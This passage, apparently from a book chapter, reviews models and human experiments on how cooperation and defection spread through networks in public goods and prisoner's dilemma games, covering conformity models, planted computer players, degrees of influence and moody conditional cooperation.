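In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) tested conformity in a group game. Each player belongs to a group centred on itself and to one centred on each neighbour. In every group, each cooperator pays 1 into a pot and defectors pay nothing. The pot is then multiplied by r and split equally among all members. They placed 1,000 players with four neighbours on average on a ring, on a small-world network (the ring with 5% of its links redirected at random) and on a scale-free network. Half the players cooperated at the start.

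On the ring, each player's neighbours are the two nearest on either side, so every group has five members. Suppose one player defects and everyone else cooperates. All five of the defector's groups contain four contributors, so it earns 5 × 4r/5 = 4r. The cooperator two places away shares three groups with the defector, and its other two groups have five contributors. It earns (3 × 4 + 2 × 5)r/5 − 5, or 4.4r − 5. Under payoff imitation the defector can copy it only if

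4.4r − 5 > 4r, or r > 12.5.

A longer row of defectors is easier to break up because its members exploit fewer contributors. The table gives the condition for the defector at the end of the row. Manfredi and colleagues work out the first four cases, and the same arithmetic gives the last.

| Defectors in a row | Earnings of the one at the end | Best-paid cooperator it can copy | It can switch if r exceeds |
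|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4r | 4.4r − 5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 3.2r | 4r − 5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 2.6r | 3.8r − 5 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 2.2r | 3.8r − 5 | 3.13 |
| 5 or more | 2r | 3.8r − 5 | 2.78 |

At r = 4, therefore, only rows of four or more defectors can shrink. A small core of defectors survives permanently, and about 98% of players cooperate.

Conformity removes this core. In the model, player i picks a random neighbour j and copies its move with probability

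wᵢ × (payoff term) + (1 − wᵢ) × (share of i and its neighbours who make j's move).

The payoff term is proportional imitation, and wᵢ is the weight that i gives to earnings. The rule is less strict than following the majority, since a player sometimes copies a move that few others make. With four neighbours and no weight on earnings, a cooperator defects in the next round with probability 5%, 20%, 45% or 80% when one, two, three or four of them defect. A lone defector who gives earnings a weight of 0.9 still has an 8% chance of returning to cooperation each round, although no cooperator earns more than it does.

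Manfredi and colleagues drew each player's weight at random, with averages of about 0.9 (weak conformity), 0.5 (moderate) and 0.1 (strong). The table shows the average final level of cooperation.

| Network and r | No conformity | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, r = 3 | 70% | 81% | 87% | 100% |
| Ring, r = 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small-world, r = 3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
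| Small-world, r = 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Scale-free, r = 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Scale-free, r = 3 | 70% | 68% | 33% | 43% |
| Scale-free, r = 4 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 49% |

On the ring, compact clusters give cooperators a local majority, and conformity helps them convert the remaining defectors. At r = 2, where defectors earn higher payoffs, everyone on the ring defected with or without conformity. On the small-world network, conformity mostly pushed the population the rest of the way to whichever outcome payoffs already favoured.

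Conformity did the most harm to cooperation on the scale-free network, because hubs began to follow their less connected neighbours. Every run with conformity on this network ended in all cooperation or all defection, so the 71% at r = 4 means that cooperation took over in about 71% of runs. Under strong conformity, raising r from 3 to 5 increased that share only from 43% to 54%, while at r = 2 cooperation took over in a fifth of runs, where payoff imitation alone always ended in defection.

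## Defectors planted among human players

In the models so far, the modeller chooses a rule for how players respond to their neighbours and works out its effect on the network. In experiments with people, we want to find out what that rule is. One way is to plant seeds, as in the models, and measure how their neighbours respond. Suri and Watts (2011) did this on networks of 24 players in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. Watts had earlier shown how one switch can set off a cascade among players with fixed thresholds. This experiment tested whether people pass on their neighbours' behaviour at all.

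### The game and the five networks

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each of the five neighbours. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 on each point, while the neighbours gained 2 in total. If everyone contributed all their points, each player earned 24 in a round. If nobody contributed, each earned 10. A player who gave nothing while all five neighbours gave everything earned 30.

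Giving nothing is equivalent to defecting, but players could also give any amount up to the full contribution, so they could respond partially to a neighbour. Treated as a giving game, this one has a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 3.3, because a full contributor gives up 6 points, or 1.2 per neighbour, and each neighbour receives 4. The weak-selection condition b/c > k would require a ratio above 5.

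After each round, players saw their own total earnings so far and what each neighbour had contributed, but not what their neighbours had earned. The experiment could therefore detect conditional cooperation but could not test it against payoff imitation.

Of the 113 sessions, 40 only checked the method. In 24 of them, groups of four repeated an earlier laboratory experiment and contributed amounts very similar to those in the original. In the other 16, a lower rate of pay made little difference. The remaining 73 sessions used networks of 24 positions with five neighbours each. These ranged from four separate groups of six, in which everyone was linked to everyone else (clustering 1.00), to a random network (clustering 0.09). In between were two separate networks of twelve, a ring of tightly linked groups, and a small-world version of that ring. Players could not tell the networks apart because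 each saw only five neighbours.

In 23 sessions, people filled all 24 positions. Contributions declined similarly over the ten rounds on every network, and the differences between networks were not significant in any round (smallest p = 0.17). Sessions that began with high contributions tended to stay high, but the network could not have affected first-round contributions because players had not yet seen any of it. With three to eight sessions per network, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as many models predict.

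An earlier experiment by Cassar, with 18 players, found less cooperation on a small-world network than on a ring or a random network. Suri and Watts object that the gap was already about as wide in the first 20 of the 80 rounds as at the end, so it probably came from who happened to be in each session.

### One planted neighbour for every player

The absence of a network effect could mean that people do not respond to their neighbours. To test this, Suri and Watts ran 30 sessions in which computer programs played four of the 24 positions. The programs contributed all 10 points in every round in 13 sessions and nothing in the other 17. The participants did not know that some neighbours were programs. Suri and Watts placed the programs so that each person had one as a neighbour, except on the random network, where two people had two and two had none.

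On all five networks, people gave more when the seeds gave everything and less when the seeds gave nothing. The effect was no larger where clustering was high. Two linked people gave more similar amounts than two unlinked people, and sharing a seed as a neighbour made the amounts more similar still, but those amounts could as easily be low as high.

For the cooperating seeds, Suri and Watts also calculated how many extra points the 20 people gave for each extra point the seeds gave relative to ordinary players. There were five people to each seed, so dividing this number by five gives the average response of one person to one extra point from a seed.

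| Network | Clustering | Extra points from people per extra point from seeds | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of six | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| Two networks of twelve | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| Ring of groups | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.28 |
| Small world | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A person thus gave roughly a fifth of a point more for every extra point from the seed. That figure includes the influence of the other four neighbours, who had also raised their contributions because each of them had a seed too. If r is a person's response to a one-point change by any single neighbour, and x is the total change per person, then

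x = r(1 + 4x).

With x = 0.2, r is about 0.11, so a person would pass on a little over half of a change that all five neighbours made together. Across the five networks, the same calculation gives fractions between 0.49 and 0.66. These estimates are rough because they assume that people respond in proportion to their neighbours' changes, and they average over rounds in which people may still have been adjusting.

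### Seeds placed in pairs

When every person has a seed as a neighbour, the experiment cannot show whether influence travels further. In another 20 sessions, Suri and Watts placed the four seeds in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two seeds as neighbours and others had none but were two steps from one. They had to leave out the separate groups of six, since nobody in them can be two steps from anyone.

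People two steps from the seeds gave slightly less than people in the same positions in sessions without seeds. People next to two seeds gave more than people next to none, but less than people next to one. Suri and Watts interpret this as free riding, in which people want others to contribute first but are tempted to exploit neighbours who give a great deal. The payoffs don't create that temptation, because a player gains 0.6 from each point kept, whatever the neighbours give. The cause must be either how people feel about generous neighbours or differences between sessions, since the people with one seed played in different sessions. Experience with the game does not seem to be the cause, because people who had played as many as 40 times gave neither more nor less than newcomers.

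All the seeds in these 20 sessions were cooperators. Defecting seeds appeared only in other sessions, where they were neighbours of nearly everyone. The experiments therefore show that a permanent defector lowers its neighbours' contributions, but not whether the effect reaches the neighbours' neighbours.

Other researchers who planted cooperating programs have also found weak effects. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, linked each of 16 people to one program. Without programs, cooperation fell from 65.1% to 36.4% over 30 rounds. The decline was similar when the programs always cooperated and when they repeated the person's last move. A reliable neighbour may raise cooperation a little in each round without stopping its decline. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when the program offered people the chance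 to cut a link to a defector. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, describes another experiment in which people knew that programs were present but not which players they were. The programs' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but cooperation did not rise significantly across the network.

### Why a response need not become a cascade

Suppose everyone on a large random network has five neighbours and gives 6 points, and each player changes their contribution by half of any change in their neighbours' average. One player then stops contributing for good. The average among each neighbour's own neighbours falls by 6/5 = 1.2 points, so each neighbour gives 0.6 less. A player two steps away has one neighbour in five who gives 0.6 less, so the average they respond to falls by 0.12 and they give 0.06 less. A player three steps away gives 0.006 less.

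On a random network, there are about four times as many players at each further step from a planted defector, but each of them loses a tenth as much, so the total loss falls with distance.

| Steps from the defector | Players | Loss per player, half response | Total loss, half response | Loss per player, threshold θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 6 |
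| 3 | 80 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 6 |

These figures include only the effect of the change as it spreads outwards. Players also influence the neighbours who influenced them, but the losses are only slightly larger (0.63, 0.065 and 0.007) once everyone has finished adjusting. In a threshold cascade, the effect does not weaken as it spreads, because each new defector withdraws its whole contribution.

*Graph Neural Networks for Causal Inference Under Network Confounding* (2022) gives a general version of the argument for models in which people respond to their neighbours' average. If each person passes on a share β of a change, then leaving out everyone more than s steps from a person alters the prediction for that person by at most a constant times βˢ. At β = 0.5, this limit halves with each step. The limit allows for many distant players changing at once, so a lone defector's influence fades even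 faster.

With one seed beside every player, the losses are larger. A defecting seed then lowers each person's contribution by 1 point out of 6, because the other four neighbours also contribute less. The drop in each person's contribution, x, satisfies x = 0.1 × (6 + 4x). If people matched their neighbours' average exactly, r would be 0.2 instead of 0.1 and x would be 6, so contributions would end at zero.

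The half response also explains why the network made no difference. When everyone has five neighbours, each player's contribution makes up one fifth of the average for each of those neighbours. If responses are proportional, the average contribution in one round depends only on the average in the round before, whatever the network's structure. Suri and Watts say instead that clustering reinforces low contributions as much as high ones. Spencer attributes such results to too many people defecting at the start, but relies on simulations with sharp thresholds. The results with planted players give some support to a graded response, since a sharp threshold would make it hard to explain why effects were so similar on all five networks.

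A proportional response cannot fully explain the results, though. In this example, it would lead neighbours of two cooperating seeds, each giving 4 points more than usual, to raise their contributions by at least 0.8, and neighbours of one seed in the spread-out design to raise theirs by 0.67, but people showed the opposite pattern.

Other experiments suggest that people match others only in part. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) show in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that contributions to public goods decline mainly because many people want to give somewhat less than others do. This decline happens without a planted defector. For example, if everyone gives 90% of what their neighbours gave in the last round, an average of 6 points in round one falls to 2.3 by round ten. Boosey finds the same partial matching on networks in *Conditional Cooperation in Network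 Public Goods Experiments*, along with some people who always give everything and some who always give nothing. Those people don't respond to their neighbours, so influence can't spread through them.

Suri and Watts attribute the partial response to the game's incentives. In a game where players gain by matching their neighbours, as in Morris's model, one player's change gives the next a reason to change too. In a public goods game, a neighbour's decision to stop contributing does not increase what a player can gain by stopping too.

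### The claim of three degrees

Fowler and Christakis (2009) had come to a very different conclusion a year before these results appeared. *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* reported that contributions spread over up to three degrees of separation, so one person can influence another through two intermediaries.

They reanalysed a public goods experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter with 240 participants, who played six periods in groups of four. In each period, everyone received 20 money units and chose how many to contribute, and each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. Groups changed after every period so that no two people met twice. In one version of the game, people could also pay to punish members of their group, and each unit spent took three from the person punished.

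Fowler and Christakis treated two people as linked if one had seen the other's contribution in the previous period. Suppose E is in a group with F and then in a group with A. F and A never meet, so if F's contribution affects what A gives later, the effect must have passed through E. The experimenters assigned the groups, so such a link cannot come from generous people seeking each other out.

The table shows how much more a person contributed for each extra unit from someone at each distance, one period later per step.

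| Degrees of separation | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

In the game without punishment, influence reached two degrees, and the evidence for a third degree comes from the version with punishment. Fowler and Christakis also found that people who had met a generous player were still giving more four periods later. Adding up the significant effects, they estimate that one extra unit in the first period led three people to give 1.8 units more over the next four periods, and nine others to give 1.2 more. Lower contributions spread in the same way, and people responded as strongly to a change between 0 and 10 units as to one between 10 and 20.

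Suri and Watts reply that distance means something different in the two designs. In their networks a player keeps the same neighbours throughout, while in the regrouped design each step outwards is also a step forwards in time, so part of what looks like spreading may be one person's habits persisting. The objection is fair for the 1.8 units, which come from people who met the original contributor, but less convincing for the 1.2 units, because F and A are different people who never met.

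The two studies disagree less when their effect sizes are compared. If all three of a person's groupmates gave one unit more, the person would give about 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 units more in the next period, close to the response of a little over half on the fixed networks. Passing 0.19 through two people gives 0.036, which is within the uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.10 around the measured 0.07. At these rates, a seed on the fixed networks who gave 4 points more than usual would raise the contributions of someone two steps away by between 0.15 and 0.3 points out of 10. An effect that small is easy to miss when contributions vary considerably between sessions. Both data sets are therefore consistent with an influence that fades quickly, and the dispute is largely over whether to call the small remaining effect a cascade.

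Regrouping also helps influence spread, because each generous or selfish act reaches three new people, who carry it to groups that have not yet seen it. On a fixed network, a player's acts reach the same five people every round. Those people's other neighbours influence them in other directions, and they can learn to exploit a neighbour who always gives. The total of three extra units therefore depends on constant regrouping, as Fowler and Christakis partly acknowledge when they limit the figure to a network with this structure.

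The estimate at three degrees is harder to reconcile with an effect that fades at each link. A direct effect of 0.18 should shrink to 0.006 after three links, but the estimate is 0.06, even larger than at two degrees. Punishment is another possible channel, because a person whom F punishes may give more in the next group. Fowler and Christakis find such an effect at two degrees, but not at three.

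*Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) applied the same analysis to other data, from groups of three playing for six rounds. Without punishment, each extra unit a group member contributed led a player to contribute 0.14 more in the next round, and there was no evidence of influence beyond one degree. Influence reached three degrees only when punishment was cheap for the punisher and costly for the target, and again the third degree (0.08) was stronger than the second (0.05). We would not expect that pattern if influence spread through a chain of people imitating each other's contributions. In the game without punishment, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma, direct influence appears in both data sets, but influence at two degrees appears in only one.

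### Fixed and changing networks

Fowler and Christakis later worked with Jordan, Rand and colleagues on *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), which reanalysed an experiment where groups of about 20 people kept at least some of their neighbours from round to round. Cooperators gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 100. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. On the fixed network, the links never changed. In two other conditions, the experimenters picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and let one member of each pair make or break the link. Players saw their neighbours' moves but not their earnings.

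Players could only cooperate or defect, so Jordan and colleagues estimated separately the chance that a cooperator would switch to defecting and the chance that a defector would switch to cooperating. The table applies their estimates for the fixed network to a person with four neighbours in the third round. The last row gives the share of rounds that person would spend defecting if those chances never changed.

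| Defecting neighbours, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cooperator defects next | 11% | 18% | 29% | 42% | 57% |
| Chance that a defector cooperates next | 40% | 36% | 31% | 27% | 23% |
| Share of rounds spent defecting | 22% | 34% | 48% | 61% | 71% |

Each additional defecting neighbour raises the chance that a cooperator switches to defection, with no threshold, and that chance exceeds one half only when all four neighbours defect. Even with no defecting neighbours, 11% of cooperators switch. Players spend 22% of rounds defecting when all four neighbours cooperate and 71% when all four defect, so the response is again well below one-for-one.

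Cooperators respond to their neighbours more strongly than defectors do, which is the main feature of moody conditional cooperation. On the fixed network, a cooperator's odds of defecting are about ten times as high when all the neighbours defect as when none do. A defector's odds of cooperating are only about twice as high when all the neighbours cooperate as when none do.

Letting people change their neighbours weakened the spread of cooperation but not of defection. When 30% of pairs could change their link, defectors in the first four rounds were about as likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did. From round five, when people were making few new links, defectors were more likely to start cooperating if their neighbours cooperated. Jordan and colleagues suggest that defectors cooperate early on to attract new partners, and they found that people who had just gained more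 neighbours responded less to their neighbours' behaviour. They had expected the chance to attract partners to make cooperators less sensitive to defecting neighbours too, but defection spread in all conditions and all rounds. They suggest that people want to retaliate, and that defecting is quicker than waiting for a chance to cut a link.

These estimates cover only one step of influence, so they cannot settle the dispute over three degrees. They are also weaker causal evidence than the results from planted players. After the first round, a person's neighbours may be defecting because that person defected earlier, whereas a planted player's behaviour cannot be a response to anyone.

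### A selfish player at the start of a chain

Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, tested whether selfishness spreads beyond one step, which the paired seeds had left open. They used chains in which influence could follow only one path. The first person in the chain played a two-player public goods game with a seed, a computer player that contributed either 9 or 1 of its 10 tokens. That person then played one game with the second person, who next played with someone new. The participants were 125 students who believed all their partners were people.

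The seed influenced the person who had played with it, and a selfish seed did so substantially more than a generous one. There was no evidence that either kind influenced the second person. Participants' reported expectations of their next partner accounted for much of the direct influence. People who had met a selfish partner expected less from a stranger and gave less themselves.

The stronger effect of selfishness agrees with the behaviour of cooperators on the fixed network, but not with Fowler and Christakis, who found that people respond equally to high and low contributions. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gray and colleagues in which people who had received nothing from a previous player later gave less to others. Those who had received everything gave no more than those who had received half.

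Influence had a good chance to travel along the chain because each person had only one partner at a time and nobody else's behaviour could mask it. But only about 31 people were in the second position for each kind of seed, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Each pair also met only once, while a defector on a fixed network faces the same neighbours every round and can wear down their cooperation. None of these experiments placed a permanent defector on a fixed network and measured the people two steps away.

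## 1,229 people on a lattice and on a network with hubs

The fixed networks in the experiments described so far had at most 24 positions, which left little room for clusters of cooperators. Their players also saw only their neighbours' moves, so they could not have copied the best-paid neighbour. Two Spanish experiments had hundreds of people play a game very close to Nowak and May's and showed them their neighbours' earnings after every round.

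### 169 students on Nowak and May's grid

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students in Madrid on a virtual 13-by-13 grid whose opposite edges connect, so that everyone had eight neighbours. In each round, a player chose one of two colours and played it against all eight. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. This is the one-parameter game at T = 10/7, or about 1.43, without self-play. At that temptation, a lone defector among players who imitate the best converts its eight neighbours to defection, and defection spreads no further.

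The same people played three parts in a row. In the opening part (47 rounds), they kept the same neighbours. In the reshuffled part (60 rounds), the researchers moved everyone to a new position after each round. In the closing part (58 rounds), players were in a new arrangement and again kept the same neighbours. Players knew about these changes but not when each part would end.

Cooperation started above 50% in the opening part, fell for about 25 rounds and then levelled off. In the closing part it started at 32% and levelled off sooner. In the reshuffled part it stayed around 20% throughout, roughly where the other two parts ended. Fixed neighbours encouraged people to try cooperating at first, but did not raise the final level.

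When Grujić and colleagues simulated imitate-the-best on this grid with these payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, depending on the starting arrangement, and never near the observed 20%. More than 70% of the players' actual moves matched the move of the best-paid player nearby, but many would match by chance because there were only two moves to choose from. To find out how many, the researchers randomly rearranged the players' recorded sequences of moves on the grid a thousand times. The rearranged grids had about as many matches as the real one. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported copying the best-paid neighbour. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot exclude the rule entirely, so a few people may still have used it.

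### The larger experiment

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, kept these payoffs and recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. They randomly assigned 625 students to a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network with hubs, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. According to the formula behind this network, more than half of them had just two neighbours. Both groups played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds in which each player's neighbours changed every round but their number stayed the same.

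Cooperation followed almost the same course on both networks. It began at around 60%, dropped quickly to around 40%, and then declined slowly to around 30%. Models of payoff imitation predict much more cooperation than this, especially on a network with hubs. When the neighbours began to change every round, cooperation started from this low level.

The comparison between the two networks is stronger than the comparison between fixed and changing neighbours, because people were randomly assigned to a network and both groups played at the same time. The rounds with changing neighbours always came second, so they may have started low partly because of what people had already learned.

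Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found no significant relation between a player's number of neighbours and how often that player cooperated, though the estimates for hubs are imprecise because there were so few of them. The design probably weakened any effect of hubs, because the screen scaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours. This hid the high totals that make hubs influential under payoff imitation. Even so, the earnings that players saw did not help predict their next moves.

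### How people responded to their neighbours

Both teams then looked at how often people cooperated after each possible situation. They separated people who had just cooperated from people who had just defected, and fitted a straight line to each group:

chance of cooperating = a + b × (share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round).

*On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) gives the values for the 2010 experiment. For the 2012 lattice, a is 0.457 and b is 0.122 after cooperating, and a is 0.350 and b is −0.149 after defecting. The table shows the two ends of each line.

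| | After cooperating, no neighbour cooperated | After cooperating, all neighbours cooperated | After defecting, no neighbour cooperated | After defecting, all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, opening part | 44% | 60% | 26% | 26% |
| 2010, closing part | 34% | 98% | 21% | 21% |
| 2012, lattice | 46% | 58% | 35% | 20% |
| 2012, network with hubs | 48% | 60% | 31% | 28% |

This pattern is called moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected cooperate less often, and are no more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. On the 2012 lattice they were less likely to, which looks like exploitation.

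In the closing part of the 2010 experiment, a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours had a 2% chance of defecting in the next round, and each neighbour who defected instead added 8 percentage points. The chance was 26% with three defecting neighbours, 50% with six and 66% with all eight. It did not jump at any particular number of defectors, so no value of θ describes these players.

Neighbours' choices mattered much less on the 2012 lattice than in 2010. A cooperator defected in the next round with probability 42% when all four neighbours had cooperated and 54% when none had, a difference of 3 points per neighbour. Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers grouped the players, because the 2012 lines cover everyone, including people who nearly always defected whatever their neighbours did.

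The response also depended on whether neighbours would meet again. In the part of the 2010 experiment that reshuffled neighbours every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again the more of their neighbours had cooperated. It makes no sense to reward or punish the previous neighbours when the next ones will be different. A conformist, who follows the majority, would have no reason to respond differently to fixed and changing neighbours.

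### What the averages can hide

The lines describe the average response of many people, and an average can rise smoothly even if every individual has a sharp threshold. The line for the closing part in 2010 would look the same if 2% of cooperators always defected next, 8% had θ = 1, another 8% had θ = 2 and so on up to θ = 8, and the remaining 34% never switched. Cimini and Sánchez note in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) that the data are too noisy to estimate individual players' responses. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) allows for both by mixing gradual responders with players who need a set number of cooperating neighbours.

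However, sharp thresholds alone cannot explain the 2012 results. About 40% of cooperators defected even after all their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, which a player with a threshold of one or more would never do.

The gap in how often people cooperate after cooperating and after defecting is also weaker evidence of "moods" than it looks. Suppose half the players cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Four in five of the players who just cooperated belong to the first half, so 68% of them cooperate again. Only 32% of those who just defected cooperate next. Scrambling the players' positions therefore leaves the gap in place, as Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues point out, and removes only the slope.

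The slope after cooperating does show that people respond to their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues still found the moody pattern after excluding everyone who nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) offers a rival explanation. Players weigh selfishness against a norm, and each has their own changing probability of cooperating. On this account, the moody pattern appears across the population, but no individual follows it as a rule.

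Some of the gap in 2012 may come from the software. If a student took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose for them, repeating their last move 90% of the time. It made about a tenth of all moves. If the fitted lines include those moves, we estimate that removing them would shrink the gap from 19 percentage points to about 12 for players on the lattice with 30% of their neighbours cooperating. In 2010, the computer rarely made more than four of the 169 choices in a round.

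Results from other experiments differ on how people behave after defecting. Jordan and colleagues summarise three earlier experiments on fixed networks in which defectors were no more likely to start cooperating when more of their neighbours cooperated. In their own data, defectors did respond, though less than cooperators. In the groups of four studied in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, people cooperated more when more of the others had, whether they themselves had just cooperated or defected. Their own last move only raised or lowered their baseline level of cooperation. There is thus better evidence that people's choices depend on their own last move than that defectors completely ignore what others do.

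### Three kinds of player in one population

In the closing part of the 2010 experiment, Grujić and colleagues classified 91 of the 169 players as moody conditional cooperators. Another 69 defected more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, and the remaining 9 cooperated that often.

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, worked out how much cooperation such a mixture produces. Their method treats every player as if the neighbours were an average sample of the whole population. Fixed cooperators cooperate with probability 0.8 in every round, and fixed defectors with probability 0.2. Let y be the share of all players who cooperate, and m the share of moody players who do. With the values they took from the 2010 data, a moody player cooperates with probability

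- 0.38 + 0.62y after cooperating, and
- 0.15 − 0.1y after defecting.

In the next round, the share of moody players who cooperate is therefore

m(0.38 + 0.62y) + (1 − m)(0.15 − 0.1y).

Cooperation is steady when this equals m, which gives

m = (0.15 − 0.1y) / (0.77 − 0.72y).

The whole population's cooperation is the weighted average of the three kinds of player. With 9 fixed cooperators, 69 fixed defectors and 91 moody players,

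y = (9 × 0.8 + 69 × 0.2 + 91m) / 169 ≈ 0.124 + 0.538m.

Both equations hold when y is about 0.24 and m is about 0.21. At that point, a moody player who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.53, and one who has just defected cooperates next with probability 0.13.

The result is slightly above the 20% in the experiment, because 33 of the 69 defectors never cooperated and 6 of the 9 cooperators always did. If we give those players cooperation probabilities of 0 and 1, cooperation settles at about 20%. This agreement is not an independent test, because the researchers estimated the responses from the same experiment.

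Moody players end up cooperating about as rarely as the fixed defectors in this calculation, and the fixed defectors contribute little to this decline. If everyone were moody, cooperation would settle at 21%, and it would stay at 100% only if nobody ever defected. If one player defects while everyone else cooperates, that player has a 95% chance of defecting again. Each neighbour has eight neighbours, one of whom has defected, so each defects with probability 0.62/8. The eight neighbours together add 0.62 defectors on average, which makes about 1.57 defectors in the next round, and the number keeps growing.

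Defection can therefore spread among people who have no threshold for defecting, even if the first defector doesn't defect permanently. It spreads here because moody players almost never go back to cooperating after they defect. Players in Suri and Watts's experiment partially matched their neighbors and didn't get stuck this way, so the effect of one defector faded with distance.

### Why the network drops out

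Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated the same mixture with 10,000 players on a lattice, on a random network and on a network with hubs. The final level of cooperation was indistinguishable on all three and matched the calculation, which includes no network.

One reason the network doesn't affect cooperation here is that players look only at moves, not earnings. Under payoff imitation, the network matters because it affects who earns most. In the simulations, the network changed how earnings varied between players, but not how much they cooperated.

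The other reason is the straight-line response, which would also explain why the network made no difference in Suri and Watts's experiment. Everyone there had five neighbours, but the round-to-round swings average out even when players have different numbers of neighbours. Suppose a quarter of the population cooperates, and compare a cooperator who has 4 neighbours with one who has 16. The share of neighbours cooperating varies more for the first, but it averages a quarter for both, so both continue to cooperate with an average probability of about 0.54. With a sharp threshold, the swings would change the average. If players cooperated only when at least half their neighbours did, the one with 4 neighbours would cooperate in 26% of rounds and the one with 16 in only 3%.

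The same cancellation applies to a single defection. A defecting hub reaches more neighbours than a player with two links, but each neighbour's response to one defector is inversely proportional to that neighbour's own number of links. Averaged over all players, one defection among cooperators therefore produces 0.62 new defectors on any network where everyone has at least one link.

A network could still matter if cooperators clustered, because only players who have just cooperated respond to cooperation, and clusters would therefore cooperate more than the calculation assumes. But at the steady state, nearly half of the moody cooperators defect in any given round, so clusters probably break up before they can grow. In the closing part of the 2010 experiment, the nine consistent cooperators had an average of 1.3 neighbours of their own kind, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. Grujić and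 colleagues decline to call this clustering because there were only nine such players.

The lines fitted in 2012 also give similar levels of cooperation on the two networks. If everyone on a network follows its average line, cooperation settles at 37% on the lattice and 39% on the network with hubs. Both figures lie between the 60% at the start and the 30% at the end, as expected from lines fitted to all 51 rounds.

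The calculation does not reproduce the slow decline. If all moody players start by cooperating, the 2010 mixture falls from 66% cooperation to 24% in seven rounds and then stays there. Among the students, cooperation took about 25 rounds to level off in 2010, and in 2012 it was still drifting down long after the initial drop. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that moody players gradually turned into permanent defectors, and found that the number of people who rarely cooperated grew during the game.

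Grujić and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2010. They compared the first 20 rounds with the last 20 to see whether people were playing GRIM, a strategy of cooperating until disappointed and then always defecting. Behavior didn't change in the closing part, and in the opening part people became only slightly less likely to return to cooperation after defecting. But the number of players who mostly or always defected rose from 41 in the opening part to 74 in the reshuffled part, so some people changed type between parts.

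### Learning from one's own earnings

In the 2010 experiment, the three kinds of player earned about the same, so nobody had much to gain by switching, and the mixture seemed able to last. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez tested this in a well-mixed population with a version of payoff imitation, in which kinds of player that earn more become more common. All three kinds could coexist in groups of up to four players, smaller than the groups of nine on the 2010 grid. The range of starting mixtures that led to coexistence shrank as groups grew. They found no lasting mixture of all three kinds for groups of five, and proved that none exists when groups are very large.

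Cimini and Sánchez searched more widely by describing each simulated player with three numbers: the chance of cooperating after defecting, and the starting point and slope of the line that gives the chance of cooperating after cooperating. A thousand players with randomly drawn numbers played on a lattice, on a network with hubs or in a well-mixed population, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The players revised their numbers under the same seven rules as in the researchers' other study, but an imitator now copied all three of a neighbour's numbers instead of a probability of cooperating.

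None of the imitation rules produced the behaviour seen in experiments. Usually only one set of numbers survived, and it differed from run to run. Imitate-the-best on a lattice was a partial exception, since the chance of cooperating after defecting and the starting point of the line tended to settle around particular values. The final level of cooperation depended heavily on the network and was often zero. Copying a random neighbour preserved one of the starting responses at random, and choosing the best reply to the neighbours' last moves always led to full defection.

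Only reinforcement learning worked. Under this rule, a player repeats what turned out well and avoids what turned out badly, judged against an aspiration level. Each round has three steps:

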